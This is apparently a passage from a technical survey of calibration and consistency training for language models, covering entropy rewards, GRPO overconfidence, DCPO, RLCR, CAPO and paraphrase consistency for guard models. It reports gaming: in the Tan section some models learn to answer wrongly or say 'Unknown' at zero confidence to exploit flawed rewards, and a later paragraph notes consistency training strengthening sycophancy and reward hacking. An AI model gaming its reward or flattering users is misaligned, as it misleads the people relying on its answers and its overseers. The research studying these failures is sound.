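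The procedure works backwards from the last step and chooses each $a_t$ to minimise log loss on real text. If another model can predict future entropy with an average error of at most $\delta$, the final gap per step is at most about $2\delta$, plus a small term for imperfect optimisation. The log loss is no higher than before. But the procedure needs a separate predictor for every step and every token, which means 50 million predictors for 1,000 steps and 50,000 tokens. Cao and colleagues call it impractical and offer it as evidence that better methods may exist.

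### Rewarding low entropy

Some training methods deliberately lower entropy, whereas the confidence penalty for classifiers raises it. One such method, *entropy minimisation*, comes from semi-supervised learning. Grandvalet and Bengio proposed in 2004 that a classifier with few labels should also learn to make confident predictions on unlabelled examples.

Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, apply the idea to language models through reinforcement learning. The model samples several responses to a question, and training raises the probability of those with the highest reward. With $p_t$ as the next-token distribution at step $t$ of a response of $T$ tokens, the reward is

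$$-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(p_t).$$

The method does not require correct answers. Up to a constant, its objective is the confidence penalty's $\mathrm{KL}(p \parallel u)$ with the sign reversed. Intuitor, a method published at about the same time, rewards $\mathrm{KL}(u \parallel p)$, which is the label smoothing term with the sign reversed.

The table gives accuracy in percent for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. GSM8K contains school mathematics; MATH500, AMC and AIME contain competition mathematics; and GPQA contains advanced science questions. A comparison model received a reward only for putting its answer in the required format.

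| Training | GSM8K | MATH500 | AMC | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.6 | 76.2 | 42.3 | 11.0 | 31.1 |
| Format reward | 91.3 | 77.4 | 45.8 | 15.6 | 33.8 |
| Low-entropy reward | 91.1 | 82.3 | 51.8 | 27.0 | 36.5 |

The format reward explains only part of the gain. Models trained with it averaged 52.8%, as did those trained with random rewards, while those rewarded for low entropy averaged 57.7%. The largest gain was on AIME, which had only 30 questions, so that 11-point gain is between three and four questions. The models trained on the test questions, without the answers, for every benchmark except GSM8K. On GSM8K, which had separate training questions, the low-entropy reward raised Mistral-7B from 38.1% to 49.2%.

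The method probably works because a model's more confident responses to a question are more often right, so reinforcing them moves probability toward right answers. When the confident responses are wrong, the same training makes the errors more frequent and more confident.

Prabhudesai and colleagues report that confidence and accuracy rose together during training, and they conclude that the models are well calibrated overall. But they did not measure calibration error, and confidence and accuracy can both rise while the gap between them grows. For example, if accuracy rises from 50% to 60% while confidence rises from 70% to 95%, the gap grows from 20 to 35 percentage points. The reward is highest when the model is certain of every token, whether or not the answer is right. The researchers also found that confidence in the tokens of the final answer was only weakly related to accuracy, and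 they warn that overconfidence could make the method fail badly.

### Training toward a stated distribution

The right amount of entropy depends on the request. A model asked to toss a coin should answer heads and tails equally often, but a model asked for the capital of France should almost always give the same answer. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) train models on requests that specify the distribution exactly, such as a request for one random number from a normal distribution with a given mean and spread. They use *calibration* to mean agreement with the requested distribution, not agreement between confidence and accuracy.

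They compared two ways of training:

- *Soft targets* give the correct probability of every possible next token. If the request is for a whole number from 1 to 10 and each digit is a token, the first token should be "1" with probability 0.2, because both 1 and 10 begin with it. After "1", the model should stop half the time and write "0" half the time.
- *Hard targets* are numbers drawn at random from the requested distribution, which the model learns to predict with ordinary cross-entropy.

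Both losses are lowest when the model's probabilities equal the requested ones. Unlike the confidence penalty and label smoothing, they have no bias toward the uniform distribution. Each hard target carries less information, so the hard-target method used about ten times as many training steps. With the same number of steps, the two methods gave statistically indistinguishable results.

Baldelli and colleagues trained 12 models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters on 24 kinds of distribution and tested them on 12 other kinds. Training typically reduced the Wasserstein distance between the models' samples and the requested distribution by a factor of two to four. No single sampling temperature gave the original models both valid numbers and an equally good fit.

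The training also affected requests that never mention a distribution, such as a request to name a random city. When Qwen3-14B answered each such request 100 times, the share of distinct answers rose from 10.9% to 49.1% with soft targets. This share rose in nine of the 12 models and fell in the other three, including Llama-3.2-1B, where it fell from 52.5% to 17.7%.

Most of the smaller models lost some general ability. A combined score on five short benchmarks fell from 0.36 to 0.30 for Qwen3-0.6B with soft targets but rose from 0.68 to 0.72 for Qwen3-14B. The clearest loss was in school mathematics. Baldelli and colleagues suspect that training on bare numbers discourages the long reasoning such problems need. Each benchmark had only 100 questions, so small changes could be due to chance. Log loss on ordinary text stayed the same or improved in 11 of the 12 models, which suggests that the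 training did not simply flatten every prediction.

### Why right-or-wrong rewards can cause overconfidence

Developers often train models to reason through *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. A program checks each answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A common algorithm, *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), samples a group of responses to each question and computes an *advantage* for each one:

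$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the response's reward, and $m$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If six of eight responses are right, each right one has an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. Training raises the probability of responses with positive advantages and lowers that of the rest.

This reward is not a proper scoring rule. Suppose a model cannot tell 100 questions apart, and the answer is A for 60 of them and B for the other 40. Training with NLL leads the model to give A a probability of 0.6. A model that answers A with probability $q$ gets an average reward of $0.6q + 0.4(1-q)$, which is highest at $q = 1$. Training for the reward therefore leads the model to give A a probability of 1, although A is right only 60% of the time. "I don't know" also gets the same reward as a wrong answer, so a guess never scores lower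 than admitting uncertainty, and any confidence the model states has no effect on the reward.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on mathematics problems. The model's average confidence on AIME 2024, based on token probabilities, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. They state that the best possible model for this reward puts all its probability on one correct response. But their proof shows that any mixture of correct responses does equally well, so the reward allows the model to collapse onto one response without requiring it.

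Calibration improved by one measure and worsened by another. Averaged over five sets of mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 49.0% to 60.4%, and ECE fell from 0.311 to 0.248. But a measure restricted to overconfident bins rose from 0.312 to 0.362. The stated formula for this measure can never give a value above ECE, so the reported values must come from a different formula, perhaps one that averages over only the predictions in those bins.

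The paper defines confidence as the product of all the token probabilities, but 500 tokens at 0.99 each have a product of 0.007, so a value of 0.88 is probably an average per token. That average doesn't estimate the chance that the answer is right. When models state their confidence in words, reasoning training doesn't always seem to harm calibration. In Michael and colleagues' tests, reasoning models were much better calibrated than chat models when guessing ages at death.

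### The gradient-conflict proposition

Ma and colleagues argue that accuracy and calibration pull an overconfident model in opposite directions. Take one question. Let $R(y)$ be 1 if response $y$ is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $\phi(y)$ be the confidence attached to it. The model's accuracy $A$ is the average of $R$ over its responses, and its confidence $C$ is the average of $\phi$. Training can aim to raise $J_{\text{acc}} = A$ or $J_{\text{cal}} = -\ell(C, A)$, where $\ell$ is a calibration loss. The proposition states that

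$$\bigl\langle \nabla J_{\text{acc}}, \nabla J_{\text{cal}} \bigr\rangle_{F^{-1}} = -\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial C}\,\mathrm{Cov}(R, \phi) < 0.$$

The product on the left compares the two gradients, using the Fisher information $F$ to measure each change by its effect on the response probabilities. A negative value means that a small step toward higher accuracy increases the calibration loss.

The paper states these assumptions:

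- The model is overconfident on the question, so $C > A$.
- Right responses tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones, so the covariance is positive.
- The calibration loss increases with confidence whenever confidence is above accuracy.

Under these assumptions, moving probability from wrong responses to right ones raises average confidence, which is already too high. But the proof treats the accuracy inside the calibration loss as fixed, even though training changes it, and the assumption it cites for this step never appears in the paper. The exact formula also requires a model that can change each response's probability independently, while a real network shares its weights across responses.

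Whether the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy appears to grow or shrink during training can depend on whether accuracy is held fixed in the calculation. Suppose a model gives a right response half the time, with confidence 0.9, and a wrong one half the time, with confidence 0.8. Its accuracy is 0.50 and its average confidence is 0.85, a gap of 0.35. If training raises the share of right responses to 0.6 and leaves the two confidence levels unchanged, average confidence rises to 0.86. The gap then grows to 0.36 if calculated with the old accuracy, but shrinks to 0.26 with the new accuracy of 0.60.

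This holds generally for a squared gap. If $\bar\phi_R$ and $\bar\phi_W$ are the average confidences of right and wrong responses, letting accuracy change gives

$$\bigl\langle \nabla J_{\text{acc}}, \nabla J_{\text{cal}} \bigr\rangle_{F^{-1}} = 2(C-A)\,A(1-A)\bigl(1 - (\bar\phi_R - \bar\phi_W)\bigr).$$

Confidences lie between 0 and 1, so this is never negative for an overconfident model. Moving one percentage point of probability from wrong to right responses raises accuracy by one point and confidence by at most one point. The proposition therefore applies to calibration losses with a fixed accuracy target and does not prove that the two goals conflict in general.

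### Separating the answer from the confidence

Ma and colleagues' remedy is *Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization* (DCPO). The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then a confidence between 0 and 1. The tokens before the marker learn only from whether the answer is right. The tokens after it learn only from the reward

$$-\bigl|\,c - \bigl(\lambda m + (1-\lambda)R\bigr)\bigr|,$$

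where $c$ is the stated confidence, $m$ is the share of right answers in the group and $\lambda$ is usually 0.5. If six of eight answers are right, the target is 0.875 for a right answer and 0.375 for a wrong one. The group's accuracy makes the target less noisy, while the individual result helps separate right answers from wrong ones. The two parts still share the same network, so the separation is incomplete.

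The table gives averages for Qwen3-8B over the five problem sets, in percent. RLCR, a method by Damani and co-authors, combines accuracy and calibration in one reward.

| Training | Source of confidence | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Token probabilities | 49.0 | 31.1 |
| GRPO | Token probabilities | 60.4 | 24.8 |
| GRPO | Stated | 57.4 | 37.2 |
| GRPO | Separate predictor | 60.4 | 27.1 |
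| RLCR | Stated | 56.5 | 13.9 |
| DCPO | Stated | 60.8 | 12.8 |
| DCPO without separation | Stated | 57.3 | 25.8 |

DCPO matched GRPO's accuracy and had the lowest ECE. Without the separation, accuracy fell by 3.5 points and ECE doubled. This result is better evidence for the separation than the proposition is. On LiveCodeBench v5, a set of programming problems, GRPO had an accuracy of 32.0% and an ECE of 39.3%, DCPO had 31.4% and 22.3%, and RLCR had 26.7% and 23.1%.

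RLCR's loss of accuracy on the mathematics problems depends on the baseline. It scored 3.9 points below the GRPO model, but only 0.9 points below when the GRPO model was also asked to state its confidence. The comparison also omits a simple remapping of the GRPO model's stated confidence, fitted on held-out questions as in temperature scaling. The separate predictor, a small network that takes the token probabilities as input, did not improve on the raw token probabilities.

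### Rewards that make wrong answers pay

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, point out that DCPO's reward is not a proper scoring rule. If a model is right 60% of the time and cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones, DCPO's target is 0.8 for right answers and 0.3 for wrong ones. Stating a confidence of 0.8 then maximises the expected reward, because the reward uses an absolute difference, which favours the more common target. DCPO's measured ECE is low, so this flaw did not dominate in practice.

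Their main concern is a reward that pays a model to answer wrongly. A reward based on the Brier score alone is highest for a wrong answer with a confidence of 0. Adding a reward for being right helps, but only if it is large enough. Consider the reward $R - k(R - c)^2$. A model that is right with probability $p$ and states $c = p$ earns, on average,

$$p - k\,p(1-p).$$

With $k = 1$, RLCR's reward, this is $p^2$, so a higher chance of being right always gives a higher expected reward. With $k = 2$, it is $p(2p-1)$, which is negative below $p = 0.5$. At $p = 0.3$, an honest attempt has an expected reward of −0.12, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 has a reward of 0.

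Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with these rewards. The table gives accuracy in percent on HotpotQA and on the easy problems in DeepMath, a mathematics dataset. For HotpotQA, the model had to answer questions from supplied passages after the researchers removed two at random.

| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | Medium | Hard | DeepMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 | 53.1 |
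| Brier score only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| $k = 2$ | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 | 0.0 |
| $k = 1$ (RLCR) | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 | 51.1 |
| Brier–log hybrid | 61.1 | 40.0 | 19.2 | 33.1 |

With $k = 2$, accuracy on HotpotQA fell by the largest proportion on the hard questions, as the formula predicts. Some models learned to answer "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. On BigMath, a mathematics dataset, the same reward hardly changed accuracy, so a flawed reward does not always lower it.

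Tan and colleagues also order the sound rewards from overconfidence to underconfidence, with the right-or-wrong reward at the overconfident end, RLCR's in the middle, and the Brier–log hybrid at the underconfident end. If a model is right 80% of the time, stating a confidence of either 0.95 or 0.65 instead lowers RLCR's reward by 0.0225. The hybrid's reward falls by 0.127 at 0.95 but only 0.038 at 0.65. Trained models mostly followed this order, including Qwen3-4B and Gemma 4 E2B on the HotpotQA questions. The order describes the direction of calibration errors, not how much accuracy is lost under each reward. The hybrid lost 20 points on DeepMath even though its formula never rewards wrong answers, so a sound incentive does not guarantee successful training.

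### When the Brier score improves and accuracy falls

In Tan and colleagues' tests with Qwen2.5-3B, RLCR's reward lowered accuracy by at most 2.1 points. But when Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with RLCR for 1,000 steps in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, accuracy on AIME peaked at around step 400 and then fell, while the Brier score kept improving.

The average RLCR reward is accuracy minus the Brier score. If accuracy falls from 0.30 to 0.28 while the Brier score falls from 0.20 to 0.15, the reward rises from 0.10 to 0.13. The best possible model would have both high accuracy and good calibration, but training can improve one while worsening the other. The Brier score can also fall without any improvement in calibration. A perfectly calibrated model with accuracy $p$ that gives every answer the same confidence has a Brier score of $p(1-p)$, which falls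 from 0.21 to 0.16 as accuracy drops from 0.30 to 0.20.

Training length may explain part of the difference between the studies, but not all of it, since Ma and colleagues saw lower accuracy with RLCR after only about 120 steps. The studies also used different models, data and algorithms.

Arora and colleagues' own method rewards a model for abstaining instead of stating a confidence. A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns $c$ and a wrong answer earns 0. Ordinary reinforcement learning with this reward can collapse. With $c = 0.4$, Qwen3-1.7B-Base learned to abstain on every training problem. Once nearly all responses are abstentions, the gradient is close to zero and training cannot recover. They therefore maximise

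$$(1-c)\log p_S + c\log(1-p_E),$$

where $p_S$ and $p_E$ are the probabilities of a right and a wrong answer. The logarithm keeps the gradient large when right answers become rare. On AIME, the most cautious setting of the 4-billion-parameter model reduced wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9% of responses and right answers by only 3.1 points. It abstained on roughly three quarters of the problems.

### Improving the ranking of answers

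Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, report that calibration can improve without a loss of accuracy. They measure calibration by how often a right response has higher confidence than a wrong response to the same question, with confidence defined as the average log probability per token. This calibration measure is a form of AUROC and captures refinement, so a high score does not mean that confidence matches accuracy.

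They found that the ranking became steadily worse during GRPO training while accuracy improved. Without the division by $\sigma$, and with the sampled responses held fixed, GRPO has the same gradient as a loss on pairs of responses. For a pair with one right and one wrong response, let $t$ be the right response's confidence minus the wrong response's. GRPO's loss for the pair is $-t$, which gives every pair equal weight, even if the right response already has much higher confidence. Minimising this loss does not guarantee a better ranking, though the theorem does not show that the ranking must get worse.

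Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization (CAPO) replaces it with

$$\log\bigl(1 + e^{-t/\tau}\bigr),$$

where $\tau$ sets the scale. Apart from a constant factor, a pair has a weight of 0.73 at $t/\tau = -1$, where the wrong response has the higher confidence, and 0.05 at $t/\tau = 3$. Training therefore concentrates on pairs in the wrong order. CAPO also ignores right responses that the original model found very unlikely, which may be lucky guesses, and wrong responses that it found very likely, which may contain only a small slip.

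Wang and colleagues tested CAPO on six mathematics benchmarks, using Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. For the smaller model, the ranking measure improved by up to 15%, and accuracy was similar to GRPO's or better. When the system sampled several answers and used confidence to choose among them, accuracy rose by up to 5%. Temperature scaling could not produce these gains because it preserves the order of the confidences.

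## Consistency under rephrasing in language models

A language model can give different answers to two questions that mean the same thing. Consistency training for text perturbs the input with a paraphrase or a new prompt format, where image methods use noise or rotation, and trains the model to give the same distribution over answers. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, give an example from MedGemma-4B, which answers questions about medical images. For one chest X-ray, the model answered "yes" to "Is there pleural effusion?" with a probability of 0.9998. When the question was "Is pleural fluid present?", the probability of "yes" fell to 0.35, so the answer became "no".

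Language models tend to give more distinct answers to a question when they are tested on more paraphrases of it. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports this pattern for benchmark questions with up to five paraphrases.

Sadanandan and Behzadan first trained MedGemma with only a symmetric KL penalty between its answers to a question and to a paraphrase. The model soon answered "yes" to every question, the constant solution illustrated by the clinic model, and its accuracy fell to the level of guessing. Adding cross-entropy with the correct answer prevented the collapse. On 158 questions, answers that flipped under rephrasing fell from 23 to 7, and correct answers fell from 133 to 130, a drop within chance variation. On X-rays from another collection, flips fell from 13.6% to 7.8% and accuracy rose from 66.4% to 69.4%.

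A penalty may have no effect if ordinary training already gives similar predictions to similar sentences. In *Why Agent Caching Fails and How to Fix It* (2026), adding a penalty to a small classifier of user requests changed accuracy from 91.6% to 90.9% and consistency from 89.4% to 89.0%.

### Training on the majority answer

Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025), in *Flip-Flop Consistency*, train without any correct answers. They use the model's own majority vote as the label:

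1. Write each example in several prompt formats, between 4 and 15 depending on the dataset, and record the model's probability for each possible answer.
2. If more than half the formats lead to the same answer, use it as the label. Otherwise, skip the example.
3. Train the model to give this answer in every format, using ordinary cross-entropy.
4. Choose the formats that favour the majority answer by the widest margins and average their distributions. Pull the remaining formats toward this average with a KL penalty, and pull the chosen formats toward one another with a Jensen–Shannon penalty.

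Suppose seven of ten formats lead to "yes" and the method chooses the three most confident of them. The predictions from the other four "yes" formats and the three "no" formats then move toward the predictions from those three. If every format already gives the same answer by a wide margin, step 4 applies only the Jensen–Shannon penalty. Swarm distillation, an older method, in effect pulls the predictions from all formats toward their average, including those from formats that lead to wrong answers.

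Hejabi and colleagues tested the method on 11 language tasks with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The table shows six of them. F1 balances false alarms against missed cases, and agreement is the chance that two randomly chosen formats lead to the same answer. Both are in percent.

| Task | F1 before | F1 after | Agreement before | Agreement after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 35.4 | 70.3 | 50.9 | 77.0 |
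| ANLI R1 | 39.2 | 58.4 | 52.3 | 78.9 |
| StoryCloze | 85.4 | 96.3 | 85.2 | 97.3 |
| CB | 31.7 | 31.8 | 46.7 | 50.3 |
| WSC | 42.4 | 41.7 | 74.3 | 75.2 |
| WiC | 11.5 | 10.0 | 85.0 | 87.0 |

Across all 11 tasks, F1 rose by an average of 8.9 points and agreement by 11.6. Almost all of the improvement came from the majority label. Without step 4, F1 rose by 8.4 points and agreement by 11.7. Swarm distillation raised F1 by only 1.4 points and slightly lowered agreement.

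The method failed on CB, WSC and WiC, where the majority answers were least reliable. Agreement still rose on all three, so the method would have looked successful if only agreement had been measured. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on WinoGrande, agreement rose from 80.9% to 98.9%, but F1 reached only 66.8%. At that level of agreement, the model must be making nearly all its remaining errors in every format.

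Hejabi and colleagues did not evaluate calibration. Their loss may cause overconfidence because it treats the majority answer as certain. If the majority answer is right 70% of the time, a model that fits the majority labels perfectly is overconfident by 30 percentage points.

### Training guard models on paraphrases

A *guard model* screens text, such as a chatbot's answers, for harm. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) found that such models often change their verdict when the wording changes. One model gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a 0.98 probability of being safe, but gave another polite refusal only 0.41.

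Their training method also needs no human labels:

1. A language model paraphrases each response, then judges which paraphrases keep the meaning.
2. The guard model scores every version.
3. The method combines these scores into one target.
4. Training minimises the average absolute difference between the scores and the target.

The target depends on how the scores are spread after conversion to logits. It is the 25th percentile if a few versions look much safer than the rest, the 75th if a few look much less safe, and about the 40th if the spread is roughly even, which leans slightly toward caution. For scores of 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.60 and 0.95, the target is 0.12, while the mean is 0.38.

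The mean was a poor target. It often produced the fewest flips, but it did so by pushing scores toward "safe", and accuracy fell. After training with it, some guard models no longer rated any paraphrase as confidently unsafe, a partial version of the collapse seen in MedGemma.

Pinneri and Louizos trained six guard models and tested their accuracy and calibration on BeaverTails, a set of responses with human safety labels. The table gives the results as percentages, with and without temperature scaling.

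| Guard model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ECE before | ECE before, scaled | ECE after | ECE after, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard 1B | 68.4 | 71.6 | 28.7 | 18.1 | 18.6 | 12.0 |
| LLaMA Guard 8B | 72.5 | 74.6 | 25.6 | 17.4 | 18.2 | 11.8 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 80.1 | 80.5 | 4.7 | 5.6 | 9.0 | 7.3 |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 81.2 | 83.3 | 8.7 | 8.7 | 13.0 | 4.5 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 47.8 | 49.0 | 48.4 | 32.2 | 42.8 | 22.0 |
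| ShieldGemma 9B | 47.6 | 48.6 | 48.4 | 38.5 | 44.4 | 23.7 |

Accuracy rose slightly in all six models. The paper reports that expected calibration error (ECE) fell by up to 40%, but the largest drop in its tables is about 35%, for LLaMA Guard 1B. ECE rose for both Granite models, which were already fairly well calibrated. Temperature scaling alone did about as well as the training on the LLaMA Guard models and better on the other two families.

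The fitted temperatures suggest why the results differ. Training lowered the best temperature for LLaMA Guard from 5.0 to about 3, which means the models became less overconfident. For the Granite models, it fell from about 1 to 0.75 and 0.57, which means training made them underconfident. The method therefore seems to lower confidence much as an entropy penalty does, helping overconfident models and harming well-calibrated ones. Pinneri and Louizos instead see a fundamental connection between consistency and calibration.

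Combining the training with temperature scaling gave the lowest ECE in five of the six models. However, the untrained LLaMA Guard and ShieldGemma models all reached the maximum allowed temperature of 5.0. A higher limit might have lowered their ECE further and narrowed the gap with the trained models.

Consistency improved more clearly. For LLaMA Guard 8B, the share of responses with at least one flipped paraphrase fell from 44.5% to 24.7%, averaged over three ranges of the original score. The gains carried over only partly to styles not used in training, such as legal jargon and pirate talk. Flips became more common in three of the six models among responses they had confidently rated safe, rising from 18.9% to 26.9% for Granite Guardian 8B.

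### Sampling several phrasings without training

Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, leave the model unchanged. They paraphrase a question, sample answers to each version and pool them. The more the pooled answers differ in meaning, the less confident the system is. To measure this, they turn each answer into a vector $Y$ and add up the variances of its entries. The total splits into two parts:

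$$\text{total variance} = \text{average variance within a phrasing} + \text{variance between phrasings}$$

The second part measures how much of the uncertainty comes from wording. With two phrasings and six answers to each, chance alone would make this part about 17% of the total, by the paper's estimate. For Llama 2 on the TriviaQA trivia questions, it was 34% in the base model and 38% in the chat model.

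The table compares two ways to use 12 sampled answers, with values given as percentages. Cox and colleagues call the result calibration, but they measure it by AUROC, which reflects only ranking.

| Model and data | 12 answers to one phrasing | 2 answers to each of 6 phrasings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, TriviaQA | 83.5 | 86.4 |
| GPT-3.5, Natural Questions | 69.2 | 72.0 |
| Llama 2 base, TriviaQA | 87.5 | 88.1 |
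| Llama 2 base, Natural Questions | 77.8 | 77.9 |
| Llama 2 chat, TriviaQA | 79.2 | 83.6 |
| Llama 2 chat, Natural Questions | 68.1 | 73.1 |

Paraphrasing helped GPT-3.5 and the Llama 2 chat model but made little difference for the base model, which was less sensitive to wording. In separate tests with GPT-3.5, paraphrasing improved AUROC without lowering accuracy. Raising the sampling temperature also improved AUROC but lowered accuracy. Unlike temperature scaling, it changes the model's answers.

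### Agreement on a wrong answer

As Horowitz and Gal showed for neighbouring images, averaging cannot remove an error that the predictions share.

Shared errors are common even in recent models. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) gave GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 questions from four financial datasets, each with up to ten kinds of change, including paraphrasing, translation, reordering the options and adding irrelevant text. They scored agreement from 0 to 1 and counted 0.8 or more as consistent.

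| | Right | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Inconsistent | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |

Inconsistent answers were wrong almost six times as often as consistent ones, so consistency is informative. But 60% of all errors were consistent, and in 77.7% of those cases the model gave the same wrong answer to every version. Accepting only consistent answers would lower the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8% but still let most errors through. The same questions recur under different changes, so the rows are not independent and the exact percentages are less certain than the large counts suggest.

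Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 1.0 reduced consistent errors only slightly, from 5.2% to 5.05% of all cases. Comparing models is also of limited help, because their errors are correlated. Both models were consistently wrong on 159 of 4,264 shared items, compared with about 45 expected if their errors were independent.

Training for consistency could make such errors more stable. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) applied seven consistency methods to models with known flaws. Sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, decreased in only 43 of 174 tests and became stronger overall. Reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, decreased in 111 of 175. Reliance on misleading patterns in the data did not change overall. The effect of consistency training therefore depends on the model's initial behaviour.

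### When the answer should change

Some changes of wording alter the right answer. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, separate two requirements. If $g$ is a change to the input $x$ and $f$ is the model, *invariance* asks that the answer stay the same, and *equivariance* asks that it change in a matching way:

$$f(g(x)) = f(x) \qquad\text{and}\qquad f(g(x)) = g'(f(x))$$

If a model gives a claim a probability of 0.8, it should give the claim's negation 0.2. If it gives both 0.8, its probabilities contradict each other, even if they stay the same when the claim is paraphrased. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) tested for this kind of contradiction in opinion simulations with Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. For every model, the mismatch between "true" and "false" versions was larger than the change caused by paraphrasing, whether or not the model saw evidence. A paraphrase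 test alone would therefore understate how inconsistent these models are.

Zhang and colleagues also reversed the meaning of some questions, so that a different answer became correct. Of the consistent errors in this test, 85.7% were the same answer to every version. The models may have failed to detect the reversal and so repeated an answer that should have changed.

Model-written paraphrases can accidentally change the meaning. Pinneri and Louizos tested their automatic judge on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. Only 64% of the pairs it accepted were close in meaning. That share should be higher for real paraphrases, because only a quarter of the test pairs were close in meaning. A stricter cutoff raised the share to 92%, but the judge then accepted only 6.5% of the close pairs.

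Even a faithful paraphrase can change how harmful a sentence is. In one example, "They are required to return to their respective national jurisdictions" becomes "They should go back to their own country." LLaMA Guard 8B gave the two sentences safety scores of 0.50 and 0.02 before consistency training, and 0.19 and 0.06 after it. The second sentence is more hostile, so at least part of the original difference in scores was arguably correct. Pres and colleagues warn that consistency training can make models too rigid in this way.

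### What calibration scores miss

A confidence score can pass the usual calibration tests even if it doesn't depend on the model's answer. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) show this with a simulation in *Calibration Is Not Enough*. Each question has a probability $p$ of being answered correctly, and these probabilities are distributed uniformly between 0 and 1. An estimator that reports $p$ for every answer to a question has an ECE near zero, a Brier score of 0.17 and an AUROC of 0.83. But if the model answers "Paris" once and "Lyon" once to the same question, both answers get the same confidence, although at most one is right.

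They propose three measures to catch such failures:

- *Robustness* is 1 minus the average standard deviation of confidence when the instructions change but the answer keeps its meaning.
- *Stability* is the same quantity for differently worded answers with one meaning.
- *Sensitivity* compares the confidence gap between answers of different meaning with the gap between answers of the same meaning.

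If eight sampled answers are "1912", each with confidence 0.8, and two are "1915", each with confidence 0.5, stability is 1 and sensitivity is 0.3. All of the measures can be computed without knowing the correct answer.

Xia and colleagues tested ten ways of estimating confidence on 11 language models. The table gives averages for six of them on PopQA, a set of factual questions.

| Source of confidence | ECE | AUROC | Robustness | Stability | Sensitivity |
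|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.39 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| Token probabilities, rescaled | 0.28 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| Model judges whether its answer is true | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| Stated confidence | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.07 |
| Classifier that reads the question only | 0.08 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Classifier that reads question and answer | 0.14 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.10 |

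The question-only classifier behaves like the estimator in the simulation. It has the lowest ECE in the table and perfect stability, but a sensitivity of zero. It can help decide which questions to send to a person, but not which of two answers to the same question to choose.

The new measures depend on the range of the confidence scores, which is a weakness. Rescaling the token probabilities cut sensitivity from 0.20 to 0.04 but left AUROC at 0.84, because it narrowed the gaps between scores without changing their order. Robustness and stability have the opposite bias, since an estimator that hardly ever changes its confidence does well on both. Low sensitivity is therefore a clear sign of missing information only when the estimator never sees the answer, as with the question-only classifier.
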